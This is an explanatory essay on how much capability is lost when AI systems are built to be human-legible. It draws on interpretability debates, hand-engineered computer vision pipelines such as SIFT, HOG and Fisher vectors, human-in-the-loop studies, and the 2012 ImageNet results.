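# How much capability is lost when AI systems must be human-legible by construction

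## What does legible by construction mean, and how is its cost measured?

An AI system is legible by construction when its builders assemble it from parts that a person can read and understand, so that nobody has to reverse-engineer it later. Ordinary software is legible in this way when it is well written. Most of today's AI is instead made by setting up a very large mathematical function and letting a computer adjust it until it does well on examples, which produces a system that works without anyone knowing in detail how. Some people in AI safety would like all powerful systems to be legible by construction. The standard reply is that such systems would be far less capable. We can try to measure that loss in computer vision, where systems with human-designed processing steps and networks trained on data competed for years on the same tests.

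The choice is between a program whose steps a person can read and a trained network that scores higher but that nobody can read. Medical researchers faced this choice in the mid-1990s, when a multi-institution project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a patient's characteristics with a weight on each. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) Another program in the study, which produced if-then rules, generated the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. This pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatic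 patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to keep asthmatics out of hospital could have killed some of them. The researchers knew several ways to fix the network for asthma, but they chose logistic regression because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the network had learned.

They were probably right to worry. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that a newer readable model exposed the same problem with chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed it in the 1990s, and Caruana believes the old network had learned it too. The newer model also lost almost no accuracy. On the project's other dataset, it scored 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression, a lead close to the old networks' lead of about 0.02.

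The forty-six patient attributes are an easier case because each one already means something to people. A photograph is a grid of brightness values that mean little individually, so a vision system has to turn them into features before it can decide anything. A feature is a number or list of numbers that later steps use to decide, such as a measure of how strongly a small patch contains a vertical edge. People can write the rule for computing each feature themselves, or they can leave it to a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps controlled by adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. In training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points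 out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Research on post-hoc interpretation, or explaining a network after training, has produced results. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes rewriting trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, as readable programs, but those networks were small and their tasks simple. For large models, Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what the models do and what anyone understands of how they do it, and they warn that it may widen with scale. This is why there is interest in systems that would not need to be explained after training.

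### Search and design

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) distinguishes search from design. In search, which includes training, someone specifies a score, and an automatic process tries many candidates and keeps the one that scores best. In design, people put known materials together until something works, which Flint calls construction, and then rearrange the result into pieces that each have a short description, which he calls factorization. For example, a programmer might move part of a long, messy routine into a separate function, name it and document it in one line, and then need to remember only that line. Search involves construction but never factorization. Because nearly all programs that would do a given job are tangled, a process guided only by the score will almost certainly return a tangled one.

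Flint defines legibility in three steps. A helpful story about an artifact is simple and accurate, where accurate means, roughly, that a person who treats the artifact as though it were as simple as the story is not harmed or surprised. An artifact together with a helpful story is an abstraction layer. A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer whose parts are also comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of glue between the parts and the whole. This limit lets a reader check any one level without holding more than a fixed amount in mind. A car meets this definition, but a tree does not, even after centuries of study. A network that tells cats from dogs meets only part of it, because it has a helpful story (picture in, label out) but nobody knows how to split its inside into parts with stories of their own.

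Flint's worked example is sorting a list of integers in a setting where one wrong output would kill many people. Suppose someone trains a network to do this under favorable conditions, with correct answers easy to generate and training data unlimited, and it passes every test. The tests still give no assurance about lists longer or integers larger than those they include. Before trusting the network, Flint writes, he would go through it layer by layer, write pseudocode for what each piece seemed to do, and then judge whether the whole amounted to a correct sorting algorithm. If he were given a few lines of Python instead, he could start at that last step. He grants that the example is loaded, because sorting has a known direct solution and people turn to machine learning for problems that have none.

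Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found it loaded in another way. In the comments under the essay, he argued that the story gets its force from an artificial requirement that every output be correct or many die. He said this requirement rarely holds in practice and does not hold for AI alignment either. If a human did the network's job, he argued, the sensible response would be to ask why anyone built a system that relies on a person to sort perfectly. He thought people should respond the same way to the network and redesign the system so that it can survive a single error.

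Flint conceded that the toy problem was unrealistic, but replied that people would want an advanced AI to satisfy some invariants, meaning properties that must hold at every step without exception, such as never taking an action that pushes the temperature of the atmosphere outside the survivable range. He argued that end-to-end testing cannot establish such a property for a complicated system, so someone has to look inside. Shah agreed that such invariants would be good to have but doubted that safety comes down to a tight constraint on each output. He worried more about an AI whose motives shift in unusual situations, or drift as the world comes to differ from its training conditions, and he pointed out that human assistants pose the same risk.

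Shah's argument about perfection seems stronger. But he worries about behavior under unfamiliar conditions, and tests under familiar conditions do little to settle that. A readable mechanism would help there, though how much depends on the use. Some loss of accuracy may be worth accepting when a single failure can be ruinous, but if mistakes are separate and recoverable, the error rate is most of what matters and a readable mechanism does little to make up for any lost accuracy.

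Human design does not guarantee legibility, either. Another commenter remarked that Isaac Newton would not have worked out much about how smartphones work if he had been sent a pile of them. Flint replied that legibility is a property of an artifact together with its documentation, and that an unwieldy, poorly documented codebase is not legible even though people designed it.

### Who wants legible AI, and what for

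Flint wanted researchers to automate design so that design could scale with computing power, as search does. Later proposals would have language models do the writing, but differ on what the result should achieve.

In *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, Joar Skalse (2023) proposes that an opaque network write a readable program, which people would check and then use to produce the answers. They could trust the program without trusting the network, just as a reader can accept a mathematical proof after checking it, whatever they think of the mathematician. In Skalse's example of medical advice, developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they cannot try every input. With an expert system, a program made of explicit rules, they might be able to verify that no input leads to that recommendation. Skalse does not know whether a readable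 program could do every job, such as running a company. He argues that if no readable program could run a company, a full interpretation of a network that does must be impossible too, because the interpretation would amount to such a program. That seems right for full interpretation, but a partial one, enough to catch a dangerous plan, might be possible even where a complete readable replacement is not.

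In *Constructability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon (2024) propose that language models build an AI in plain code through pull requests, where each change is submitted separately for review. Reviewers could then see what the system aims at and trace when and why any behavior entered the code. If a program that scores job applications started marking down feminine wording, someone could find the responsible piece and delete it without retraining. Segerie and Gédéon ask for transparency rather than mathematical proof, which they consider orders of magnitude harder. They would begin with hybrids that contain small networks for narrow tasks, and they have tried the idea on a small image-recognition problem. Their plan presupposes an international agreement to keep powerful opaque systems inside laboratories.

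The company Conjecture values legibility largely because it makes accountability possible. If a programmer at a social network wrote a line of code that demoted posts by an ethnic minority, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it. A learned recommender could have the same effect without containing any such line. Conjecture therefore wants "cognitive software", in which ordinary code with tests and debugging tools surrounds tightly bounded calls to language models. Its head, Connor Leahy, has said that whether developers forgo illegible capability is ultimately a political matter. A reader replied that governance is a poor way to counter the pull toward capability.

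These proposals mostly assume that legibility may reduce performance, although the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that it usually need not. Skalse wrote that some loss of performance is acceptable "as long as it is not too large", but gave no figure.

### Four degrees of legibility

The word covers several arrangements, which give up different amounts of capability and buy different amounts of understanding.

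In a fully written system, people write every step. Examples include a sorting routine and the Moon landing autopilot, which Segerie and Gédéon mention.

In a system with human-designed features and a fitted classifier, people decide what the system computes from its input, and a computer then uses data to find the weights that best turn those features into a decision. The pneumonia project's logistic regression and the typical hand-engineered pipeline in computer vision both worked this way. A reader can say what each feature is but may still be unable to follow a decision that combines thousands of them.

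A network under a legibility constraint learns its features from training, but its developers restrict it so that people can follow more of what it does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. In one such model they could draw the complete mechanism, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, that decides whether a piece of Python text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. But Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, on tasks they had picked for apparent simplicity, so a constrained network only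 partly meets the definition of legible by construction. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked under Flint's essay whether an artifact works because of its story or because of the evaluation that selected it, and a constrained network still works because of the evaluation.

What the constraint acts on also matters. Flint was disappointed by Mike Wu and colleagues' method, which trains a network so that a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) closely matches its outputs. On one task the two agreed in about 85 to 90 percent of cases, but the tree gave no insight into the network's internals, and none at all into the cases where they disagreed.

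Finally, a readable program can call opaque modules. People can follow how the program gets from the modules' outputs to an action, but they have to rely on testing for the modules. A comment in the discussion of *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information* (2020) described the self-driving cars of the time this way, as mostly designed, with search limited to parts of perception and planning. How legible such a system is depends on how much of the computation happens inside the modules. If a program is ten lines of code that send a photograph to a large network and print the reply, people can read all ten lines without learning how the network produced the reply.

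### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of the capability gap is the difference in percentage points between the legible system's accuracy and that of the best learned network on the same task, which is the number of extra mistakes the legible system makes per hundred cases. The error ratio is the legible system's error rate divided by the network's, or the number of mistakes the legible system makes for each one the network makes. The pneumonia researchers gave up 9 points of AUC, which is an error ratio of about 1.6 if a wrongly ordered pair of patients counts as an error.

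The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a legible system starts at 70 percent on a test and a network starts at 85, and both improve.

| | Legible system | Learned network | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 30 / 15 = 2 |
| Later | 94% | 99% | 5 points | 6 / 1 = 6 |

The gap has shrunk to a third of what it was, while the ratio has tripled. Someone sorting holiday photographs would say the legible system has nearly caught up, but someone running a million safety-critical decisions a day would disagree, because the legible system would make 60,000 errors a day and the network 10,000. Point gaps tend to shrink on any test as both systems approach 100 percent accuracy, so a shrinking gap alone is weak evidence of catching up. Ratios are unreliable when the network makes very few errors, because a few mislabeled test items can then change them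 greatly.

The capability lost to legibility can also be measured as the extra data or computing power that a legible method needs to match an ordinary one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a paper on language-model training, gives the general form, called compute-equivalent gain. If method A reaches some performance with compute C, and method A′ reaches the same performance with C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain of A′ over A. If A is legible training and A′ is ordinary training, f(C) is the factor by which legibility multiplies the compute needed. The paper stresses that f can change with scale, so a factor of 10 among small models need not hold among large ones. Published results often allow only a lower bound, which *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) obtains by finding a smaller model with the improvement that beats a larger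 one without it, then comparing their training compute. These methods don't apply to a fully written program, which has no training run to scale up, and the factor has no finite value if a legible method cannot match the ordinary network's score with any amount of data or compute.

The last measure is years of lag, the time between a learned network first reaching a given score and a legible system matching it. If no legible system has matched it yet, the lag is at least the time elapsed so far. Lag is easy to misread because it depends on how many people were still working on legible systems. Once most researchers abandon a method, its lag grows by a year every year, whether or not the method could have been improved further.

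## How did hand-engineered vision work, and could people follow it?

Most of the human-designed systems that competed with neural networks in computer vision were pipelines from around 2010. We can use their scores to estimate how much capability is lost to legibility only to the extent that people could follow how these systems worked.

### From pixels to a label

A program that sorts photographs into categories such as coast, street and forest can't rely on comparing them pixel by pixel, because a slight camera movement or a passing cloud changes almost every pixel value. Designers therefore started with local descriptors, lists of numbers that summarize small regions of an image and stay nearly the same under such changes.

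The best-known descriptor is SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe described in full in 2004. *From handcrafted to deep local features* (Csurka, Dance and Humenberger, 2018) sets out its steps. The program blurs the image by several amounts and subtracts each blurred version from the next. Spots that stand out in the differences become keypoints, and the amount of blur at which a spot stands out most determines the size of the region to describe. At each pixel in that region, the program measures the gradient, meaning the direction in which brightness rises fastest and how steeply it rises. It then divides the region into a 4 × 4 grid and adds up the gradients in each square by direction. With the usual eight directions, this makes 128 numbers, which the program rescales to remove the effect of overall contrast.

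A designer could state the purpose of every step in a sentence. Choosing the region's size from the image lets the program match the same doorway in photographs taken from near and far. An even change in brightness doesn't affect the gradients. The program adds up the gradients within a square, so an edge can move by a pixel or two without changing the result much.

A photograph yields hundreds or thousands of descriptors, which the next step, encoding, turns into one list of fixed length. The simplest encoding, the bag of visual words, adapts a method of sorting documents by how often each word occurs, regardless of order. The program collects descriptors from many training images, groups similar ones automatically, and keeps the center of each group as a codeword. To encode a new image, it matches each descriptor to the nearest codeword and counts how often each codeword comes up.

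Parikh (2011) built an unusually simple system of this type in *Recognizing Jumbled Images*. The system cut each image into blocks and described each block with 120 numbers, 24 for color and 96 for texture. It grouped the blocks of the training images into 500 codewords and estimated how probable each category was when a given codeword appeared. For a new image, it matched 36 blocks to codewords, added up the 36 sets of probabilities and picked the category with the largest total. A person can follow that decision quite well because each block's contribution to the total is visible. The codewords are harder to follow because each is a point in a 120-dimensional space, with no name or assigned meaning.

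Parikh studied how people recognize photographs whose blocks had been shuffled. Adding up people's guesses about single blocks predicted their answers for whole shuffled images about as well as people's answers predicted one another's. The program's accuracy on shuffled images was statistically indistinguishable from people's on two of the three collections, outdoor scenes and objects. But people did significantly better on intact images than on shuffled ones, so a method that ignores layout discards useful information.

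Spatial pooling restores some of the layout. The program might count codewords separately in eight regions (the whole image, its four quarters and three horizontal bands) and join the counts into one list. With 500 codewords, the list has 4,000 numbers, and the program can treat a sandy texture in the bottom band differently from the same texture at the top.

Counting also loses detail, since a descriptor that barely matches a codeword adds as much as one that matches it exactly. Fisher vectors, which Florent Perronnin and Christopher Dance introduced for images in 2007, keep more. For each codeword the program stores a center μ and a typical spread σ, and it allows a descriptor x to belong partly to several codewords, with a share γ(x) for each. Apart from a constant that depends on how common the codeword is, it then records two numbers for every dimension of the descriptor:

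- the average of γ(x) · (x − μ)/σ, which measures how far the image's descriptors lie from the center and on which side;
- the average of γ(x) · [((x − μ)/σ)² − 1], which measures whether they are more or less spread out than usual.

For example, suppose each descriptor is a single number and a codeword has center 5 and spread 2. An image has two descriptors, 6 and 8, which both belong entirely to this codeword. A bag of words records a count of 2. The Fisher vector records an average deviation of (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1 and a spread term of (−0.75 + 1.25)/2 = 0.25.

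The extra detail makes the list very long. With 256 codewords and descriptors of 64 numbers, both ordinary choices, a Fisher vector has 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 entries. Pooling over eight regions increases that to 262,144. Csurka and colleagues write that bags of words and their extensions, including Fisher vectors, were the most widely used representations for image classification and retrieval for more than a decade.

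The last step is a linear classifier, which scores each category with the same kind of weighted sum as the pneumonia project's logistic regression. The usual training procedure, a support vector machine (SVM), finds weights that separate a category's training images from the rest by as wide a margin as possible. A doctor could check whether each of forty-six weights made sense, but nobody can do this for a quarter of a million weights on entries like "spread of descriptor dimension 41 around codeword 187 in the lower left quarter."

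### One HOG cell by hand

To find where an object is in an image, rather than to label the whole image, designers relied on a close relative of SIFT called HOG, for histograms of oriented gradients. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced it in 2005 to detect people. HOG divides an image into small square cells and summarizes the gradients in each. The computation is simple enough to do on paper. Here is a patch of sixteen pixels, where higher numbers are brighter:

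| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Row 2 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Row 3 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Row 4 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The left half is dark, and the right half is bright except in the bottom row, where it is darker. The four middle pixels form the cell. For each of them, the horizontal change is the value of the pixel to its right minus the value of the pixel to its left, and the vertical change is the value of the pixel below minus the value of the pixel above. The gradient's strength is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two changes, and its direction is the angle whose tangent is the vertical change divided by the horizontal change.

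| Pixel | Horizontal change | Vertical change | Strength | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2, column 2 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 40 | 0° |
| Row 2, column 3 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 40 | 0° |
| Row 3, column 2 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 40 | 0° |
| Row 3, column 3 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 20 − 50 = −30 | 50 | 143° |

The last angle is −37 degrees. HOG usually treats a change from dark to light like a change from light to dark, so we add 180 and get 143. We then divide the range from 0 to 180 degrees into nine bins of 20 degrees and add each pixel's strength to its bin. The bin for 0 to 20 degrees receives 40 + 40 + 40 = 120, the bin for 140 to 160 degrees receives 50, and the other seven stay at zero.

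The final step, normalization, divides the list of nine numbers by its length, √(120² + 50²) = 130, which leaves 0.92 in one bin and 0.38 in the other. Doubling every pixel value would double the bins to 240 and 100 and the length to 260, so the result would still be 0.92 and 0.38. Adding 30 to every pixel would also leave the result unchanged, because the differences between pixels would stay the same.

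Detectors typically used larger cells of eight by eight pixels, split each pixel's strength between neighboring bins, and normalized over groups of adjoining cells, but the principle is the same. The final numbers for our cell mean "mostly a vertical edge, with some slanted change." We can no longer tell from them which side was bright, how bright it was, or where in the cell the slanted change occurred. Anyone who reads the procedure can work out what information the numbers keep and lose before running the program on a photograph, which is not possible with the features of a trained network.

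### Finding objects by their parts

A basic HOG detector slides a window over the image at many sizes and applies a linear classifier to the cells inside. The fitted weights work like a template of where the edges should be. A single rigid template does badly with a person who might be walking, sitting or waving, so Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues developed the deformable part model. It combines a coarse template for the whole object, called the root, with finer templates for parts that can move.

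Parikh and Zitnick (2011), in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, write the score of a candidate window, in their version of the model, as a sum over the parts:

score = Σᵢ max over (x, y) of [ ŝᵢ(x, y) − (aᵢΔx + bᵢΔy + cᵢΔx² + dᵢΔy²) ]

Here ŝᵢ(x, y) measures how well the template for part i matches the image at position (x, y), and Δx and Δy are the distances from the part's average position. The expression in the inner brackets is the deformation cost, which grows as a part moves away from where it usually is. For each part, the program tries all positions and keeps the one with the highest match score after subtracting this cost.

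Suppose a head template has a = b = 0 and c = d = 0.3, the values from which Parikh and Zitnick started the fitting. If it matches with a strength of 2.0 at a spot one unit to the side of the usual place and two units below it, the penalty is 0.3 × 1² + 0.3 × 2² = 1.5, which leaves a score of 0.5. A match of 0.9 at the usual place has no penalty, so the program keeps the 0.9. It does the same for the other parts and adds up the results. Finally, non-maximal suppression deletes any window that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one, so that the program does not report the same person more than once.

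This design is probably the most readable of the successful ones from the period. When the model detects a person, someone can see where it placed each part and how much each placement added to the score. But training determined each part's template and the four coefficients that penalize its displacement, and readers supply the names of the parts themselves. In the original method, people drew boxes only around whole objects, and the training procedure placed the parts wherever they improved the score, so nothing guaranteed that a part at the top of a person was a head detector. Parikh and Zitnick point out that the parts may be better because they don't need to have a human meaning.

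### What people could see in the features

Researchers who worked with HOG usually inspected it through glyphs, diagrams that use short strokes to show the strongest gradient directions in each cell. In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues tested how well people could recognize objects from these glyphs. They took 2,000 image windows containing objects from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with twenty object categories. For each window, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, saw the glyph and chose a category. The workers, who had passed a training course and an exam, were right 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. Doctoral students in computer vision at MIT, who knew HOG well, were right 23 percent of the time and failed to identify any of the sheep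 or sofas they were shown.

The team then built a better way to view HOG features, called HOGgles. It runs HOG backward by looking for an image whose features are as close as possible to the given ones. It can't recover the original image exactly, because many images share the same features. The team's best method learned roughly a thousand pairs from about a million image patches, each pair made up of a small piece of image and the matching piece of HOG. To invert a new set of features, the program finds a combination of a few HOG pieces that reproduces them, then adds up the corresponding image pieces in the same proportions. With these pictures, workers named 38 percent of the objects correctly. Their accuracy was 68 percent for both people and television monitors, but 9 percent for potted plants. Workers still recognized bicycles better from the glyph, probably because wheels make a distinctive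 circle of strokes.

These figures are low compared with how well people recognize objects in photographs. In *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding* (2014), people named 98.8 percent of objects when shown the ordinary image inside a box around each one, though that collection was easier and had larger objects.

The pictures were more useful for explaining mistakes. A deformable part model had reported a car, with high confidence, in a patch of sea water. Nothing in the photograph resembles a car, but when Vondrick and colleagues inverted the patch's HOG features, a car appeared. They found the same for other confident false alarms, including buses detected as chairs and cherries detected as people. They concluded that more training data or a better classifier would probably not remove these errors, because HOG had already discarded the information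 needed to tell the false alarms from real cars, chairs and people. Inverting the features of a photograph of a man in a dark room also revealed a wall, a lamp post and a chair that are invisible in the photograph.

The cell worked through above explains the dark room, since normalization amplifies faint edges. But although people had designed HOG and knew every formula in it, they couldn't explain the car mistakenly detected in the sea until they had trained a second system to show them what the features contained. This was post-hoc interpretation of a hand-written feature. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the work, applied the same approach to a trained network's features and recovered blurry images with roughly the right shapes and colors. A reader can predict from HOG's formula what a single cell will ignore, but once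 hundreds of cells feed a fitted classifier, the reader needs much the same tools as for a network.

Some of what an inverted picture shows may also not come from HOG. When the team trained the method on color images, it often colored grass and sky correctly, although HOG does not explicitly encode color. The method was filling in the colors that usually go with such edges, and it may have filled in shapes in the same way.

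### People in place of pipeline stages

Devi Parikh and Larry Zitnick studied vision pipelines by having people perform individual stages. If replacing a stage with people raises the final score a lot, that stage was limiting the system's performance. The method also tests legibility, because people can take over a stage only if they understand its inputs and outputs.

In *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition*, Parikh and Zitnick (2010) replaced the classifier with people, who saw feature vectors instead of photographs and so had exactly the same information as the machine. Each vector appeared as an abstract pattern of colored squares, one for each number. The participants looked at a few labeled patterns from each category and then sorted new ones. Twenty-five people classified each test image, and the reported accuracy is the average for the best quarter of them.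 Even so, the best of ten standard classifiers consistently beat them, and a program that just copied the label of the most similar training example did about as well as they did. People stopped improving after four to sixteen training examples. When the test included some of the training patterns, people did no better on those than on new ones.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the numbers were drawn. On one task with 32 numbers per image, it ranged from 34 percent with colored bars to 50 percent with a heat map. In *Human-Debugging of Machines*, Parikh and Zitnick discuss why a good drawing is hard to find. The statistician Herman Chernoff had proposed showing data as cartoon faces, because people notice small differences between faces, but that works for at most 18 numbers, and a Fisher vector can have more than ten thousand times as many.

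One set of features in the 2010 study consisted of up to 64 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the object is round, is furry or has a head. On the PASCAL objects, these were far more informative than color or texture measurements, for both people and machines. They were also the features with the plainest meanings, but the result is limited evidence for legibility because people had supplied the attributes by looking at the photographs. Parikh and Zitnick warn that someone may mark an object as furry only after recognizing a cat. The hard part was computing the attributes from pixels, and the study had no program that did this.

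The 2011 study divided the person detector into stages. It used 50 images from the INRIA pedestrian collection and 100 from PASCAL, showing 271 people in total. To keep the work manageable, the researchers rescaled the images so that all faces were the same size. At this scale, the machine's average precision was 0.71 on INRIA and 0.46 on PASCAL. This measure has a maximum of 1 and rewards finding every person with few false alarms. The researchers then had people perform one or more consecutive stages in place of the machine, testing eight of the ten possible ways to do this.

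For part detection, ten people looked at each small patch on its own and decided whether it showed a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, another part of a person, or no person. The program combined their answers into a map with a color for each part and passed it on. For the spatial stage, people learned from examples of such maps, made from human or machine detections, and then judged whether an arrangement of colored patches was a person. For the last stage, they saw the whole image or map and drew boxes around the people in it.

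People helped most with detecting parts, where using their detections instead of the machine's raised average precision on PASCAL by as much as 0.24. Having people do the last stage added up to 0.15. Having them do the spatial stage made no consistent difference, so the simple formula with deformation costs was about as good as human judgment about how bodies fit together. Parikh and Zitnick think the possible gains are larger than these, because online workers get distracted and make mistakes.

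This suggests that people could follow some stages much better than others. The spatial stage uses a short formula and takes in a map that people can read, and replacing it with people neither improved nor hurt performance. The machine did worse than people at deciding whether a patch shows a head, and for that stage people could inspect only a fitted template. Vondrick and colleagues found that people can usually recognize an object category from an inverted template, but the template does not explain why one patch scores 0.9 and another 0.4.

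Vondrick's team also had people do the classifier's job by looking at inverted HOG pictures. For several categories they gathered about 5,000 windows that the part model had scored highly, about a fifth of which contained the object, and 25 people judged each window. People ranked the windows about as well as the model for cars, slightly better for chairs, and slightly worse for people, perhaps because we easily imagine human figures in vague shapes. Cats left the most room for improvement. Workers who saw the original photographs of the chair windows were almost perfect. The researchers concluded that the part model was already close to the best anyone could do with HOG, which is plausible but assumes that the inverted pictures preserve most of what HOG contains.

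The person-detector study points to a similar loss. Participants still recognized people and body parts well in grayscale or low-resolution images, but much less well from normalized gradients alone. People working from ordinary color or grayscale images also beat every combination of human and machine stages. Parikh and Zitnick infer that human vision may not work through the same steps as the detector. A pipeline whose stages people understand can still leave out much of the information people use.

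### Do the labels do all the work?

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that hand-built models seem more readable than they are because of the words people attach to them. His example is a small diagram of causes in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. A program that uses this diagram does not use the words, so it would behave the same way if someone replaced "season" and "sprinkler" with random strings. The same structure and code could also describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.

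Wentworth thinks interpretability should tell us what the quantities inside a model correspond to in the world. A fair test of a labeled model is therefore to remove the labels and try to work out what its parts mean, as researchers have to do with a neural network. A node labeled "tree" might not track trees, and checking whether it does is no easier than checking a neuron. He adds that neural networks at least don't give people a false sense of understanding.

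Several readers thought he had gone too far. Khripin, in *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*, describes a handwritten tree detector that looks for green pixels. It is a poor detector, but anyone who reads it knows that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth answered that this makes it uninterpretable as a tree detector, since it does not track trees. Khripin replied that every system has conditions under which it works, and that a detector that needs daylight is perfectly usable if people know about that limit. With a trained network, the limits are partly hidden in the training data, and it's hard to predict which tree species it will miss.

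Another objection, from a commenter on the essay, concerned size. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with 5 unlabeled parameters and a network needs 5,000, the commenter wrote, the smaller model is obviously easier to interpret. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the smaller model may still be easier in some technical sense, but nobody will understand either. The commenter suggested a more modest title, to the effect that logic and probability systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too." Nathan Helm-Burger wrote that even if every node in a billion-node network had an accurate description in plain English, the whole would still overwhelm people.

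Others argued that people who write a model by hand connect its symbols to the world themselves, by deciding how each one depends on the input. Wentworth responded that variables in large handwritten programs also often stop matching their names, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. He agreed that the problem is much worse in an automatically generated system than in a handwritten one of the same size. But he thought a fair comparison had to allow automatic generation, because nobody can write by hand a logical model that does everything a deep network does.

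The vision pipelines help settle some of this. Features at the bottom of the pipeline pass Wentworth's test easily. If someone deleted the name of a HOG bin, a reader could recover its meaning from the code, because the code computes only "strength of near-horizontal brightness change in this cell". Khripin is right about features like this, and we used the same kind of reasoning to predict what HOG would ignore. Wentworth is right about the top of the pipeline. The label "car" on a classifier's output describes what its designers hoped the fitted weights respond to, and the patch of sea water scored highly under that label. Codewords and parts fall in between, since a reader can see how the program uses them but has to investigate what they stand for.

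### What the vision record can measure

When a learned network outperforms one of these pipelines, the gap measures how much capability people lost by designing the features themselves. It only partly measures the capability lost to legibility, because the pipeline was only partly legible.

For the methods of that period, the difference probably understates how much performance designers would have lost by requiring full legibility. They could have used short encodings and simple rules like Parikh's tally, but they moved to Fisher vectors and large fitted classifiers because those scored better. Making the whole decision possible to follow would have meant giving up some of that improvement too.

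In other ways, the difference could overstate the capability lost to legibility. Designers chose features for accuracy and speed, not readability, and had to invent each one by hand. The results with human-supplied attributes suggest that features with plain meanings can be very informative if someone finds a way to compute them. The pipelines of 2010 don't show how well a readable system would do if its builders had a better way to find such features than trying ideas one at a time.

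## How large was the gap when learned networks took over?

In 2012, on the largest public test of image recognition, the best hand-engineered pipeline made about 1.6 times as many mistakes as a learned network. The ratio based on published scores is now about 19, but it compares a pipeline from 2013 with networks that have kept improving since then.

The test was the ImageNet challenge, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its main task, in which a system receives a photograph from Flickr or a search engine and must name the object in it. The system chooses from 1,000 categories, including stingrays, water bottles and more than a hundred breeds of dog. People gave each photograph one correct label. Many photographs show several things, so the system may make five guesses, and its top-5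 error is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong. In 2012 the teams trained their systems on about 1.2 million labeled photographs and then submitted guesses for 100,000 others, whose labels the organizers kept secret.

### Five pipelines and a network

Hand-engineered pipelines won the first two years. A team led by the electronics company NEC won in 2010 with an error of 28.2 percent, using SIFT and a texture descriptor. Xerox's European research center won in 2011 with an error of 25.8 percent, using Fisher vectors. In 2012 five of the six teams used Fisher vectors. The sixth team, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, entered the neural network now called AlexNet.

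According to the official ImageNet (2012) results and the teams' descriptions of their systems, the best pipeline came from the University of Tokyo. It described each photograph with SIFT, a color version of SIFT, a descriptor of fine texture and a summary of the overall layout, and encoded each description separately, mostly as Fisher vectors. It then fitted linear classifiers to each encoding and added up their scores with weights that were also fitted to data. Its error was 26.2 percent, and pipelines from Oxford and from Xerox with the French institute INRIA were within one percentage point of it, at 27.0 and 27.1 percent.

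AlexNet took raw pixel values as input. Five of its layers compared small patches of their input with templates, somewhat as a HOG detector does, except that its templates were learned in training. Three more layers combined the results. The network had 60 million weights and trained for about a week on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Its error was 16.4 percent.

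The gap was 9.8 points, and the Tokyo pipeline's error rate was 1.6 times AlexNet's. Chance can't explain a difference this large, since Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9 percent confidence intervals of 16.0 to 16.8 percent for AlexNet and 25.7 to 26.7 percent for the Tokyo pipeline. On a harder version of the task, which also required drawing a box around the object, AlexNet's team had an error rate of 34.2 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for the best pipeline.

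Many accounts, including *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), put AlexNet's lead at about 11 points. That matches the lead of a second entry from the Toronto team, which had an error of 15.3 percent but was trained on additional ImageNet photographs. The pipelines used only the supplied photographs, so 9.8 points is the fairer figure.

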